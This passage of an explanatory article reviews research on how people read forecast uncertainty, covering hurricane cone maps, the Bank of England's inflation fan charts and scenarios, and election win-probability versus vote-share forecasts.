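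At the middle of the forecast, people who saw the cone increased the storm's size by 0.69 of a step more than people who saw the tracks. Each step was a circle 30% larger than the last, so this is a difference of about a fifth. For wind speed, the difference was 0.85 of a step. When the researchers asked directly what the displays meant, 70% of the cone group agreed that theirs showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of the track group. The cone widens to represent forecasters' growing uncertainty about the path, but only 39% of the cone group agreed that forecasters became less certain over time, compared with 53% of the track group.

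Sampled tracks therefore reduced the misreading but did not remove it, and they introduced another. The lines on the map are a few random draws from many possible tracks, and a different draw would put them elsewhere, so it matters little whether one crosses a particular town. Padilla and colleagues tested whether people understood this by showing 43 students two oil rigs about 100 km apart, one of them on a track, and asking which would suffer more damage. The better answer was always the rig nearer the middle of the forecast, where the tracks are denser.

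People said the farther rig would be damaged more in 304 of 688 trials (44%) when it was on a track, but in 12 of 688 when the nearer rig was on one. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 35 students, who could also answer that the damage would be equal. The students gave that answer about a fifth of the time. In the remaining trials, they chose the farther rig in 238 of 420 cases when it was on a track and in 1 of 481 when it was not. *The Powerful Influence of Marks* also reports that sampled tracks can lead people to make unintended judgements about damage.

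Someone whose house lies under one line may therefore worry too much, while a neighbour between two lines may feel safe. Drawing more tracks would leave fewer gaps, but tracks that are too close together are hard to tell apart. Sampled tracks seem better than a cone for judging the storm as a whole, but riskier for judging what will happen at one address, which is what most people want to know.

Animation avoids leaving a fixed line over anyone's house. Liu and colleagues (2017) tested two static and two animated displays of the sampled tracks. According to Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), an animation with moving icons stopped people from confusing uncertainty with the size of the storm, but people thought it showed time passing. Hypothetical outcome plots could have the same problem if viewers expect anything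 that moves on a weather map to be the weather. Witt, Clegg and colleagues compared cones with a different animation of tracks, and asked people whether to evacuate towns at various distances from the most likely path. The animation made people more willing to consider evacuating towns that were far from the path but still at risk, though it also lowered some evacuation rates.

Most participants in the experiments by Padilla and colleagues had never experienced a hurricane, and only 7% had lived in a region that gets them. Floridians may read the maps differently, but the survey of Floridians gives little reason to think that familiarity solves the problem.

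### What a line alone would have led people to conclude

Henson writes that before 2002, hurricane maps showed only a line for the official track, and experts were already telling the public not to focus on it. A line with no cone looks equally exact at every point, although the typical error five days ahead is about five times the error one day ahead. In 2004, residents of Charlotte County who believed such a line would have had even less reason to leave, because the map would have shown only a storm heading for Tampa.

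The most direct experiment does not support this prediction. Wu, Lindell and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Track and Threat Information on Judgments of Hurricane Strike Probability*, showed 162 students hypothetical storms in the Gulf of Mexico. They divided the surrounding coast into eight sectors and asked for the probability that the storm would come ashore in each. Some forecasts had only a track line, some only a cone, and some both. The students gave the highest probability to the sector the track pointed towards, but did not give the others zero. The pattern of probabilities was much the same with all three displays.

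Even without a cone, the students allowed for some error in the track, which matches the earlier finding that people add their own uncertainty to weather forecasts. But the question may have helped them. Being asked for eight probabilities makes it obvious that the storm could go to more than one place, a hint that residents don't get when they glance at a television map. Joslyn and Savelli warn that questions of this kind can hide misreadings that would occur outside the laboratory.

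A single track line has one advantage over the cone, because it has no widening shape that readers can mistake for a growing storm. Joslyn and Savelli report that in an experiment by Ruginski and colleagues, people who saw only the line did not expect damage to increase over time.

The line may also have a useful effect inside a cone. *Dynamic Simulation as an Approach to Understanding Hurricane Risk Response* (Meyer, Broad and colleagues, 2013) describes an online simulation in which 356 Florida residents followed an approaching hurricane through television, radio, websites and neighbours. At four stages they reported how worried they were and what preparations they would make. The forecast map showed a cone, with a central line for half of the participants. About half of all participants opened the map.

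People who saw the line were more concerned wherever they lived, and this led them to prepare more. Meyer and colleagues had expected the line to worry people who lived near it and reassure those further away. They suggest that a line running into the coast may convince people that the storm will hit land somewhere, whereas a cone without a line may encourage them to think of all the places it could miss. The results are a reason to be careful about removing the line, but they do not show that the line would be enough by itself, because nobody in the simulation saw a line without a cone.

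Given these studies, the case against showing only the forecast line is weaker than the story of Charley suggests. People in Charlotte County had a map with the cone, and many of them apparently still relied on the point forecast inside it. A map with only the line might have misled more of them, but no experiment has reproduced their situation with and without the cone.

### How emergency managers use it

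Emergency managers, the local officials who plan for disasters and help decide on evacuations, often see the cone as part of a briefing. Eastern Research Group found that they combine it with other information when they plan. Meteorologists also use the cone more than three days ahead to get their first idea of whether a storm might reach land. The cone suits these uses well because deciding whether to keep watching a storm does not require an exact probability.

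Officials need more than the cone to decide whether to evacuate a district. Henson notes that evacuations depend largely on the risk of storm surge, and surge warnings can extend well beyond the cone. The cone also doesn't show how likely the water is to reach a given height on a given street. The NHC makes a separate flooding map for this by simulating many versions of the storm, using past forecast errors to vary its landfall, speed, strength and size. For each place, the map shows the depth that the water has a 10% chance of exceeding. An official who would evacuate if the chance of more than six feet of water were above 10% can use this map directly, but one with a threshold of 2% would need a different map.

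Officials do not always keep to these uses. After the 2004 season, interviewers found that some emergency managers had focused too much on the track. But in Wu, Lindell and Prater (2015), *Strike probability judgments and protective action recommendations*, students playing county emergency managers raised their strike probability estimates for the cities where forecasts placed the landfall as the storms approached, and generally lowered them for other cities. Estimates should change this way as uncertainty shrinks.

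Eastern Research Group also surveyed 509 decision-makers in shipping, transport, tourism and energy, most of whom had more than 20 years of experience. The cone was the most used of 14 hurricane products. Even so, respondents in every sector tended to believe that its width depended on how uncertain the forecast was for each storm. Many also thought it showed where strong winds could occur. Energy companies were the most likely to say the cone gave them all the information they needed, which is worrying given how much it omits.

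### The 2026 redesign

On or about 15 May 2026, the NHC replaced its standard cone graphic. Rhome (2026), in *Service Change Notice 26-27*, lists three changes:

- The map now shows wind watches and warnings inland as well as along the coast.
- Diagonal stripes mark places that are under both a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning.
- The whole five-day cone has the same solid shading, whereas days four and five used to be stippled.

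The first change addresses the belief that the danger stops at the coast or at the edge of the cone. Henson compares the old and new maps for Hurricane Milton in 2024, and the new one shows the hurricane warning stretching almost all the way across Florida, including Orlando. But the warnings cover only wind. Hurricane Helene killed more than 100 people in and around western North Carolina that year, mainly through flooding, a danger the new colours would not have shown.

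The NHC tested the new map during the 2024 and 2025 seasons. The National Hurricane Center (2026) reports strong user support for the inland warnings and cites social scientists' advice that they help communicate wind risk without overloading the map. A drawback of the uniform shading is that it no longer distinguishes the last two days from the first three, as the stippling did.

The NHC is still testing a second cone, which changes how much of the uncertainty the graphic covers. Officials wanted this partly because people were surprised when storms left the cone. In 2022 Hurricane Ian veered towards the cone's right-hand edge and struck near Fort Myers, less than 36 hours after the official track had pointed to Tampa Bay. Its surge flooded places well outside the cone.

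The experimental version should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time instead of 67%. If the cone were drawn with circles, its five-day radius would have to grow from 200 to about 290 nautical miles, under the bell-curve assumption used for the table. Many more people would be inside a cone each year without being hit, and some might stop paying attention.

The NHC splits each past error into an along-track part (how far the storm was ahead of or behind its forecast position) and a cross-track part (how far it was to the left or right). Along-track errors tend to be larger, especially in forecasts four or five days ahead. A circle large enough to cover them is too wide at the sides, so the NHC uses ellipses, which avoid most of the extra width.

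If the errors along and across the track follow independent bell curves, with standard deviations of 100 and 50 nautical miles, a circle that contains two-thirds of the positions has a radius of about 112 nautical miles. An ellipse that contains 90% of them reaches about 107 to each side and 215 ahead and behind. A cone drawn from these ellipses covers much more of the risk than one drawn from the circles and is slightly narrower, though it extends nearly twice as far past the last predicted position. With the NHC's real errors, the 90% cone is a little wider than the current one and noticeably longer.

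The NHC describes the ellipses as based on the 90th percentile of each kind of error. An ellipse with those two distances as its half-length and half-width would contain only about 74% of the positions in the example, because a storm can be both late and off to one side. Both distances have to be about 30% longer for the ellipse to contain 90%.

Readers who believe that the cone contains every possible track would be wrong one time in ten with the experimental cone, instead of one in three. The change doesn't help people who think the cone shows the size of the storm, and might even strengthen that impression, because the new cone is longer and still widens. It is also the same width for every storm at a given lead time, although the international meteorologists Eastern Research Group interviewed had asked for a cone that narrows when forecasters are more confident.

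The NHC planned to collect comments before deciding whether to adopt the 90% cone, and one of its meteorologists told Henson that conference audiences had received it well. The Atlantic season ended only on 30 November, leaving little time for a full study of how people read either new map. Comments would be a poor substitute. Joslyn and Savelli cite research on climate graphics in which the figures people found easiest to understand were mostly not the ones they understood best. A more useful test would show the old and new maps to separate groups, without mentioning uncertainty, and ask them what the white area means and whether a town just outside it is safe.

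## The Bank of England's inflation fan chart

The Bank of England sets the UK's main interest rate, Bank Rate, and aims to keep inflation at 2%. Its decisions mostly affect prices a year or two later, so its Monetary Policy Committee has to forecast inflation. Since 1996, the Bank has published its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that widen into the future.

The Bank's earlier chart, used from 1993, showed the forecast as a line inside a single shaded area. The area extended above and below the line by the average error of past forecasts, so inflation should have stayed inside it just over half the time. Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998), three of the Bank's economists, explain in *The Inflation Report projections* that the Bank replaced this chart because readers concentrated on the line and made too much of small changes in it. Readers also often took the edges of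 the shaded area for the highest and lowest inflation possible, much as some Floridians take the edge of the hurricane cone for the limit of where a storm can go.

### A most likely path, a spread and a skew

In the method that Britton and his co-authors describe, the Committee settled three quantities for inflation one year and two years ahead, and the staff filled in the quarters between:

- The mode is the single most likely rate of inflation. The modes for successive quarters form the chart's central path.
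- The spread is the variance of the distribution. The staff started from the Bank's forecast errors over the previous ten years, and the Committee could widen or narrow the result if it thought the future more or less uncertain than the past.
- The skew is the gap between the mean and the mode. It is positive when inflation is more likely to end up above the central path than below it.

The Bank calculated the skew by assessing particular risks. In 1997, for example, several building societies (lenders owned by their customers) became banks and paid their members windfalls. The Bank thought people would most likely spend only a little of this money in the first year, but it considered the risk of higher spending much greater than the risk of lower spending. For a risk like this, the staff ran an economic model with the alternative assumption, and the Committee decided how probable the alternative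 was. If higher spending would raise inflation by 1 percentage point and had a probability of 20%, it would add 0.2 points to the gap between the mean and the mode. The staff added up such contributions to get the skew.

The three quantities determine a two-piece normal distribution, made of halves of two bell curves that meet at the mode. If m is the mode, s₁ the standard deviation of the curve below it and s₂ that of the curve above it, then

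mean − m = √(2/π) × (s₂ − s₁), or about 0.8 × (s₂ − s₁).

If m is 2%, s₁ is 1 percentage point and s₂ is 1.5, the mean is 2.4% and inflation has a 60% chance of being above 2%. It has about a 30% chance of being above 3%, but only a 13% chance of being below 1%.

To draw the darkest band, the staff started at the mode and moved outwards in both directions, keeping the two edges equally likely, until they had enclosed 10% of the distribution. They then added eight pairs of paler bands, each pair containing another 10%, which left the last 10% as white space outside the fan. In the example, the darkest band runs from about 1.9% to 2.2% and the whole fan from 0.4% to 4.5%. The mean of 2.4% lies above the darkest band, so someone who takes that band for the average outcome will expect too little inflation.

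Wallis (1999) objected to this in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*. The Bank's goal concerned average inflation over a number of years, and the mode understates that average when the risks are mainly upward. He argued that building a forecast around the mode implies an "all-or-nothing" loss, in which missing by 0.1 points is as bad as missing by 3. The mean is the best single forecast when the loss grows with the square of the error, as the heating company's does. Wallis proposed bands that leave equal probability above and below them. In the example, the darkest band would then run from about 2.2% to 2.5%, which makes the upward risk easier to see.

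The Committee still used the skew during the inflation of the early 2020s. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Dave Ramsden, who in November 2022 described a "historically large skew" as the Bank's way of quantifying the risk of higher inflation.

Stating probabilities lets anyone later compare them with what happened, though for inflation this takes a long time. When Bank staff wrote *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, they had only 22 two-year-ahead charts to test, published between 1998 and 2003. Charts issued one quarter apart also cover mostly the same future events, so the 22 provide much less evidence than 22 unrelated forecasts would.

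### Bernanke's recommendation

After inflation surged in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. He published his review in April 2024. Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, reprint its 12 recommendations, one of which is to eliminate the fan charts. Bernanke gave three reasons:

1. The charts have "weak conceptual foundations".
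2. They convey little useful information that the Bank could not communicate more directly.
3. The public pays them little attention.

Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish its central forecast with a few alternative scenarios, and to describe the remaining risks mostly in words. A scenario is a forecast that follows from a stated assumption. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), his examples were oil prices rising much further than expected and inflation proving more persistent. He also thought scenarios could help explain past errors by showing whether a different assumption would have produced a better forecast.

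Bernanke told the committee that relying heavily on a single forecast suggests too much knowledge and certainty. His objection is close to the argument against leaving uncertainty out of a graphic. The Bank's forecast already had a fan around it, but the objection still makes sense if readers take the central figures and ignore the bands. He also said that the central forecast rests on assumptions the Monetary Policy Committee may not believe, such as the path of interest rates that financial markets expect, in which case the fan shows the uncertainty around a forecast that is not quite the Committee's own. He did not claim that better charts would have prevented the inflation, and he doubted that his recommendations would have helped much at the time.

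The Bank of England (2024) responded on the day of publication that it would act on all 12 recommendations. It agreed that fan charts had not communicated risks to the public effectively, but left open whether scenarios could replace them.

Economists who follow the Bank gave Aikman and Barwell mixed opinions of the fan chart. Kate Barker thought that the charts as constructed had "probably outlived their time", but that scenarios would be harder to adapt to uncertainty about how a known shock feeds through. For example, everyone may know that oil prices have risen by half, but not how much of the increase companies will pass on to customers. Charles Goodhart objected that there are a huge number of possible scenarios, and that choosing among them is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan. Michael Grady called removing the charts a retrograde step. Ben Nabarro worried that discussing several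 scenarios would let Committee members avoid difficult questions about strategy.

In his own contribution, Aikman raises a practical problem with scenarios. The Bank had built its fans from past errors and the Committee's judgement without using its main economic model, which suggests it doubted the model. Scenarios would depend much more on such models. If a model is wrong about how energy prices affect wages, a scenario of higher energy prices will be wrong too, and readers will have no band around it to show the possible error.

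### The forecasts of 2026

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February had a central forecast and several scenarios, as Bernanke had recommended. Then war in Iran disrupted energy supplies. The April report (2026) presented three scenarios, which Reuters (2026) reported had replaced a single forecast. In Scenario A, the mildest, energy prices followed the path that markets expected and households cut their spending sharply. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 and then fell to just below 2%. Scenario B was moderate and Scenario C was severe.

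Committee members began to describe their views in terms of the scenarios. In May, investingLive (2026) reported that Swati Dhingra thought policy was probably already tight enough to avoid a rate increase if Scenario B occurred. People could tell from this how she would respond to Scenario B, but they would also have needed the scenario's probability to work out how likely a rate increase was.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for July brought back the central forecast. The Bank kept it in the *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November, when the Committee raised Bank Rate to 4%. The November report also has two scenarios. In one, energy prices rise sharply again, and workers and companies respond with larger increases in wages and prices. In the other, demand weakens so much that they do not respond this way. The table gives the forecasts for the end of each year,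 all of which assume the interest rates that markets expected.

| Forecast | Inflation, 2027 | Inflation, 2028 | Inflation, 2029 | Economic growth, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Adverse inflation | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Weaker demand | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |

The Bank still publishes fan charts, and its November report has them for inflation, growth and unemployment. Each has a dark central band that should contain 30% of outcomes and two pairs of lighter bands that bring the total to 90%. The Bank sets the widths of the fans from its forecast errors since 2004, leaving out those of the pandemic, and the Committee no longer uses the skew to express its view of the risks. The new fan therefore resembles the hurricane cone, which is equally wide for storms that are easy to forecast and those that are hard. Leaving out the pandemic errors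 also makes the fan narrower than the full record would, and too narrow if shocks of that size recur.

Large revisions still happen. In July the central forecast for inflation at the end of 2027 was 2.1%, and by November it was 4.0%. Anyone who had treated the July figure as certain would have had to change their plans within months.

### Six ways to show the same forecast

Bernanke's second and third reasons concern what people learn from the charts, and in July 2026 the Bank published an experiment on this. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) first compared six chart formats, testing them on 300 people chosen to represent the UK public and 75 experts, including economics students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each chart showed eight periods of inflation in an invented economy and a forecast for the next three. Participants received a fixed payment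 and could earn up to £2.10 more for correct answers.

The point forecast was a plain line. The fan chart added 70% and 90% bands, and the range chart marked a single 99% interval. The box-and-whisker chart had a box for the middle 50% of outcomes and thin lines extending to 99%. A dot plot showed the best guesses of nine forecasters, and a "speedometer" dial gave a printed probability for each range of inflation. About 150 members of the public saw each format.

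The table gives the researchers' estimates for the public. For the last column, participants had to choose the right probability that inflation would fall within a given range, using broad categories such as 50–74%.

| Format | Ease of understanding (1 to 7) | Found the most likely value | Chose the right probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | under 1% |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% |
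| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | under 1% |
| Box-and-whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% |

People found the point forecast easiest to understand, but many misunderstood it. When the researchers asked how much uncertainty the chart showed, half of the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell, and the other half thought it showed little. More than three-quarters gave a specific probability that inflation would fall within the range, although the chart didn't provide one. Nearly all the experts recognised that the chart didn't contain this information.

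At least a quarter of the public must therefore have given a probability even though they said they couldn't tell how uncertain the forecast was. This may be reasonable, because the chart also showed eight past values, from which someone could roughly guess how much inflation varies. People who read weather forecasts similarly supply their own uncertainty. The answers of the half who saw little uncertainty are better evidence that a plain line misleads people, because that question was about the chart itself.

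The dot plot caused similar confusion. It shows how much forecasters disagree, which can be very little even when all of them are unsure. Many people, including some of the experts, took closely spaced dots to mean that the outcome was fairly certain.

McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts did best overall. Fan charts were clearly better than a plain line at showing uncertainty, and people found the most likely value about equally often with either. But the 50-percentage-point difference in the last column exaggerates the advantage. Nearly all the experts who saw the point forecast sensibly answered that the chart lacked the information, but they also scored zero there, so that answer apparently earned no credit. The fan chart's lead over the speedometer is also small. The speedometer did slightly better with the public on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy, and the fan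 chart's main advantage was that people disliked it less.

Half of the members of the public shown a fan chart chose the wrong probability, even though a caption explained what the bands meant. Eighty percent of experts chose the right one.

### What happens after a forecast misses

The second experiment tested how the two most relevant formats, the point forecast and the fan chart, affect what people expect over time. The researchers analysed 1,598 responses from about 800 people, each of whom went through two rounds with different invented economies. Participants saw a fan chart in one round and a point forecast in the other, in random order. Each round had four stages:

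1. Participants saw 12 years of inflation and the central bank's past forecasts, and predicted inflation for the next three years.
2. They saw the central bank's new forecast and could revise their predictions.
3. They learned what inflation had been in the first of the three years, which differed from the forecast, and could revise again.
4. They saw an updated forecast in the same format as before and made their final revisions.

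At each stage, participants also gave a range they thought would almost certainly contain the true value. They earned more for predictions close to the true value and for narrow ranges that contained it.

Central bankers call expectations "anchored" when they stay close to where the bank wants them. The study measured anchoring by how far a participant's prediction for the third year was from the central bank's. The bank's forecast had a strong but temporary effect. The share of predictions within half a percentage point of the forecast rose from 65% at the first stage to 90% at the second, fell back to 65% after the error, and rose to 84% after the update.

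The researchers chose the size and direction of each error at random. They called an error unlucky if it took inflation further from the bank's forecast for the third year. The table shows, in percentage points, how the fan chart changed people's average distance from the bank's forecast compared with the point forecast. A negative figure means that people who had seen the fan chart stayed closer. The second column uses only the first round, when nobody had yet seen the other format.

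| When people made their predictions | Both rounds | First round only |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| After any error | −0.01* | +0.02* |
| After an unlucky error | −0.05 | 0.00* |
| After a large unlucky error | −0.12 | −0.06* |
| After a large unlucky error that raised inflation | −0.25 | −0.15 |

*Not statistically significant.

At first, people who saw the fan chart followed the forecast slightly less closely than people who saw a plain line. But the fan chart helped after bad errors, and most of all after large, unexpected rises in inflation. McMahon and colleagues compare it to an insurance policy because the bank accepts slightly less influence now in return for losing less when a forecast goes badly wrong.

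In the paper's conclusion, the benefit after large unlucky errors is about five times the initial loss, 0.26 points against 0.05. The loss matches the first-round estimate, while the benefit is close to the largest estimate from both rounds combined. When both figures come from the same set of estimates, the ratio for the worst errors is about eight to one for the combined rounds and three to one for the first round.

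Whether the fan chart is worth using to protect a central bank's credibility depends on how often bad errors occur. Averaged over all the errors in the experiment, the chart made no significant difference, because people who had seen it ended up slightly further from the bank's forecast after lucky errors. If a bank counted only the chart's initial drawback and its benefit after the worst errors, using the figures for both rounds, the benefit would outweigh the drawback when those errors occurred more than about one time in eight. A bank could reasonably want the protection anyway, since it probably worries more about a large loss of credibility than about a few hundredths of a point in ordinary years.

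The protection didn't clearly last. Once participants had seen the updated forecast, the two formats no longer differed significantly after any type of error. McMahon and colleagues suggest that early protection could be more valuable outside the laboratory, where people who have lost faith in a central bank might ignore its next forecast. In the experiment, participants had to view the updated forecast as part of the task.

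The researchers found that this protective effect did not differ significantly between 70% and 90% fans, and they suggest that admitting uncertainty matters more than showing its exact size. But their estimates for unlucky errors in general are −0.11 points for the 90% fan and +0.01 for the 70% fan, so the width may matter for errors of ordinary size.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The width of the fan clearly affected how uncertain people thought inflation was. The researchers compared each participant's range with the middle half of past inflation rates, which spanned 1.25 percentage points. A range that will almost certainly contain the outcome should be much wider than that, but at every stage between 65% and 75% of participants gave a range narrower than 1.25 points.

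Among people who saw the point forecast, the average range was about 79% as wide as this middle half. If inflation follows a bell curve with that spread, a range this wide around the centre would contain the outcome only about 41% of the time. The wide fan increased the average width to 89% of the middle half, and a range that wide would contain the outcome about 45% of the time. The narrow fan had no significant effect when people first saw it.

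McMahon and colleagues describe this as people learning more realistic perceptions of uncertainty. The change is in the right direction, but a range that misses the outcome more than half the time is still far from almost certain to contain it. The payments may have made people look more overconfident than they were, because a narrower range earned more if it contained the outcome. The payments can't explain the difference between the formats, since they were the same for both.

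### Whether the experiment answers Bernanke

McMahon and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the same forecast with or without its uncertainty, then recorded what they expected to happen. People who saw only the line gave narrower ranges, and after the worst errors they moved further from the best available forecast. The experiment is unusually direct evidence about leaving uncertainty out, because most of the studies of the hurricane cone and of bus arrival times compared ways of showing uncertainty or tested whether people could read it.

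The experiment is less relevant to Bernanke's first reason, the weak foundations of the Bank's charts. The researchers used the same simple economic model to generate the inflation data and the fans, so a 90% fan contained exactly 90% of the simulated outcomes. The central bank's forecasts were also the best possible with the information available, so people were right to stay close to them. A real bank's forecast may miss because its model of the economy is wrong. If a fan chart then keeps people's expectations near that forecast, it protects the bank's reputation but harms the public.

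It also doesn't address his complaint that the public takes little notice of fan charts. Participants were paid to study the charts, whereas most people never open the Bank's reports. Sushil Wadhwani, another contributor to Aikman and Barwell's collection, similarly expected only a tiny fraction of the population to notice Bernanke's own proposals. A fan chart can influence the public mainly through journalists who reproduce it, but many journalists may report only the central figure.

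Bernanke's remaining reason was that the Bank could convey the same information more directly. A fair test would compare the fan chart with a sentence such as "inflation has a 30% chance of being above 3%", since text did well in the temperature and bus experiments. McMahon and colleagues didn't test a sentence like this. They also don't report results for scenarios, although their appendix lists questions about several kinds of scenario chart, including one that combines a scenario with a fan. Their evidence supports showing a fan instead of a plain line, but it can't show whether the Bank should prefer a fan to the scenarios Bernanke recommended.

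### What scenarios and fan charts tell a policy maker

Unlike separate fan charts for inflation and growth, scenarios show which events go together. As Britton and colleagues pointed out in 1998, someone looking at a point near the top of the inflation fan can't find the matching point on the growth fan without knowing what caused the inflation. Strong demand usually raises inflation and growth together, while a jump in oil prices raises inflation and lowers growth. The Committee can restrain demand by raising interest rates, but it can't lower the world price of oil, and after a jump in oil prices it may accept some temporary inflation to avoid weakening the economy further.

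The November 2026 scenarios make this connection, and the Bank also calculated how interest rates might need to change in each. In one set of calculations, the appropriate rates averaged 0.7 percentage points higher in the adverse scenario than in the central forecast, and 0.5 points lower in the weaker-demand scenario. A fan chart showing a 20% chance of inflation above 5% would not be enough for the Committee to decide which of these responses to prepare.

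However, the scenarios come without probabilities, and the right policy can depend on those probabilities. Suppose the Committee treats the three forecasts for the end of 2028 as the only possible outcomes. If it gives the central forecast a probability of 50%, the adverse scenario 40% and the weaker-demand scenario 10%, the weighted average for inflation is 2.3%. That is above the target, which is a reason to set higher interest rates than markets expect. If it swaps the last two probabilities, readers of the report still see the same three paths, but the average is 1.8%. That is below the target, which is a reason to set lower rates than markets expect.

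People outside the Bank face a similar problem. A company deciding whether to insure itself against inflation above 5% at the end of 2027 needs a probability to apply the cost-loss rule. The adverse scenario, at 5.5%, shows how such inflation could come about but gives no probability. The fan chart gives one, but it is based on the average size of past errors and is not skewed to reflect current risks. The company may also treat the highest and lowest scenarios as the limits of what can happen, as readers did with the edges of the Bank's chart before 1996.

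Some decisions don't require probabilities, because the same policy works under several sets of assumptions. Scenarios are well suited to finding such policies. In November 2026 the Bank's calculations pointed to rising interest rates over the following quarters in the central forecast and in both scenarios, so the Committee could raise rates without agreeing on which was most likely. How far to raise them was less clear, because in one set of calculations rates responded quickly to the higher peak of inflation in the adverse scenario. The rates for the weaker-demand scenario fell well below those for the central forecast mainly from 2028 onwards.

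They may also be the more honest choice when nobody can give a credible probability. A war can end in a week or spread across a region, and a fan based on forecast errors since 2004 contains little information about which will happen. Manski's warning about incredible certitude applies to probabilities as well as point forecasts. Even in the 1990s, the Bank noted under its fan charts that nobody could assess the probabilities with any precision.

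But scenarios are much harder to check than the fan chart. Over many years, people can count how often inflation stayed inside the fan, but Aikman asked how anyone could hold the Committee to account for its choice of scenarios. If energy prices followed the adverse path, economists could check whether inflation rose as the scenario implied. That would test the Bank's model, but not whether the Committee had taken the risk seriously enough beforehand.

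The Bank combined the two approaches in the 1990s, when the Committee assigned probabilities to alternative scenarios and showed the result in the skew of the fan chart. The Bank now publishes more of the scenarios themselves and describes the balance of risks in words. In September 2026, for example, the Committee judged that the risks to inflation were "tilted to the upside", more so than in July. That description would fit either a gap between the mean and the mode of 0.2 percentage points, which would hardly affect an interest rate decision, or a gap of a full point, which probably would.

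## Election forecasts: chance of winning or share of the vote

In an election between two candidates, every reader cares about the same threshold, half of the votes, whereas readers of an inflation forecast may care about different ones, such as 2%, 3% or 5%. An election forecaster can therefore publish a single number, the chance that a candidate will pass the threshold. The older practice is to publish the expected share of the vote with a margin of error.

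In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout?*, Gelman (2020) converts one into the other. Suppose the polls put a candidate at 52% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of winning is

P(share > 50) = Φ((52 − 50)/2) = Φ(1), or about 84%.

Here Φ(z) is the share of the area under a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. The older way to report the same forecast is 52% of the vote with a margin of error of 4 points (two standard deviations). Journalists used to call that a statistical dead heat. Gelman thinks that even someone with a perfect understanding of probability would have to think hard about this.

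Both kinds of forecast express uncertainty. The predicted vote share and its standard deviation describe the whole predictive distribution, but readers have to work out the chance of winning themselves. Giving the chance of winning directly saves them that work but doesn't show how close the vote is likely to be. For example, the table includes three quite different races in which the chance of winning is 84%.

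| Expected share | Standard deviation 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 52% | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 54% | over 99% | 98% | 84% |

The probability also depends heavily on how large the forecaster thinks the polling error could be. On the eve of the 2016 US presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 93% chance of winning, based on a lead of 1.1 points. Its forecaster later explained that he had set the minimum error in state polls too low, at under 1 point. If the error in the lead follows a bell curve, a 93% chance implies a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. A standard deviation of 3 points would have given her a 64% chance.

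### What readers make of each number

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Participants saw the expected share of the vote (between 45% and 55%), the chance of winning (between 13% and 87%), or both, for a well-qualified candidate who shared their views. People who saw only the chance of winning were 7 points more certain who would win, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who saw only the share of the vote.

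For *High Chances and Close Margins* (2018), Urminsky, Shen and Nero showed 1,244 people real forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight between August and November 2016. Each person saw either Clinton's chance of winning or her expected share of the vote, and was asked to estimate the other. The table compares the results with those for the most lopsided race in the Senate experiment.

| Experiment | Forecast shown | Readers' average estimate of the other number | Forecaster's figure |
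|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues | 55% share | 60% chance | 87% |
| Westwood and colleagues | 87% chance | 65% share | 55% |
| Urminsky and colleagues | 53% share | 59% chance | 74% |
| Urminsky and colleagues | 75% chance | 61% share | 53% |

People expect a landslide when they see a candidate's chance of winning, but think the race is nearly even when they see the vote share. Some mix up the two numbers. In the Senate experiment, 38% of participants gave the same figure for the vote share and the chance of winning. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one percentage point of it. For example, someone told that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning might expect the candidate to get 87% of the votes.

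The two formats in the Senate experiment were less equivalent than the researchers intended. Half of the people who saw a share of the vote also saw a margin of error of 2 points. According to the published formulas, this margin is a confidence interval for the average of 20 polls, while the 87% chance of winning is based on the standard deviation of the individual polls, about 4.4 points. Someone who took 55% plus or minus 2 as the range for the result should have concluded that the candidate was almost certain to win. Few people can have reasoned this way, since showing the margin of error did not change any of the answers.

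Urminsky and colleagues removed such doubts by asking about a jar of 99 red and green marbles. They told 197 people how a statistician had drawn 20 marbles and calculated either the chance that most of the jar was red or the expected lead of red over green. These details were enough to derive either number exactly from the other, and participants earned more for accurate answers. Even so, participants made the same two errors at all four levels tested.

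The forecaster Nate Silver objected that Westwood's experiment showed that people were underconfident, which he thought contradicted its central claim. Gelman couldn't find the evidence for this, but the results include it. People told that the chance of winning was 87% put it at 70% on average. They also expected too large a victory. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that both findings could be true, and that turnout depends on whether a race feels like a toss-up. Silver replied that this relied on assumptions the researchers had not tested.

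### Whether forecasts keep people at home

To test behaviour, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play five rounds of a voting game. Participants started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting for their team cost $1. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a forecast with a vote share and a chance of winning, both of which the researchers had chosen at random.

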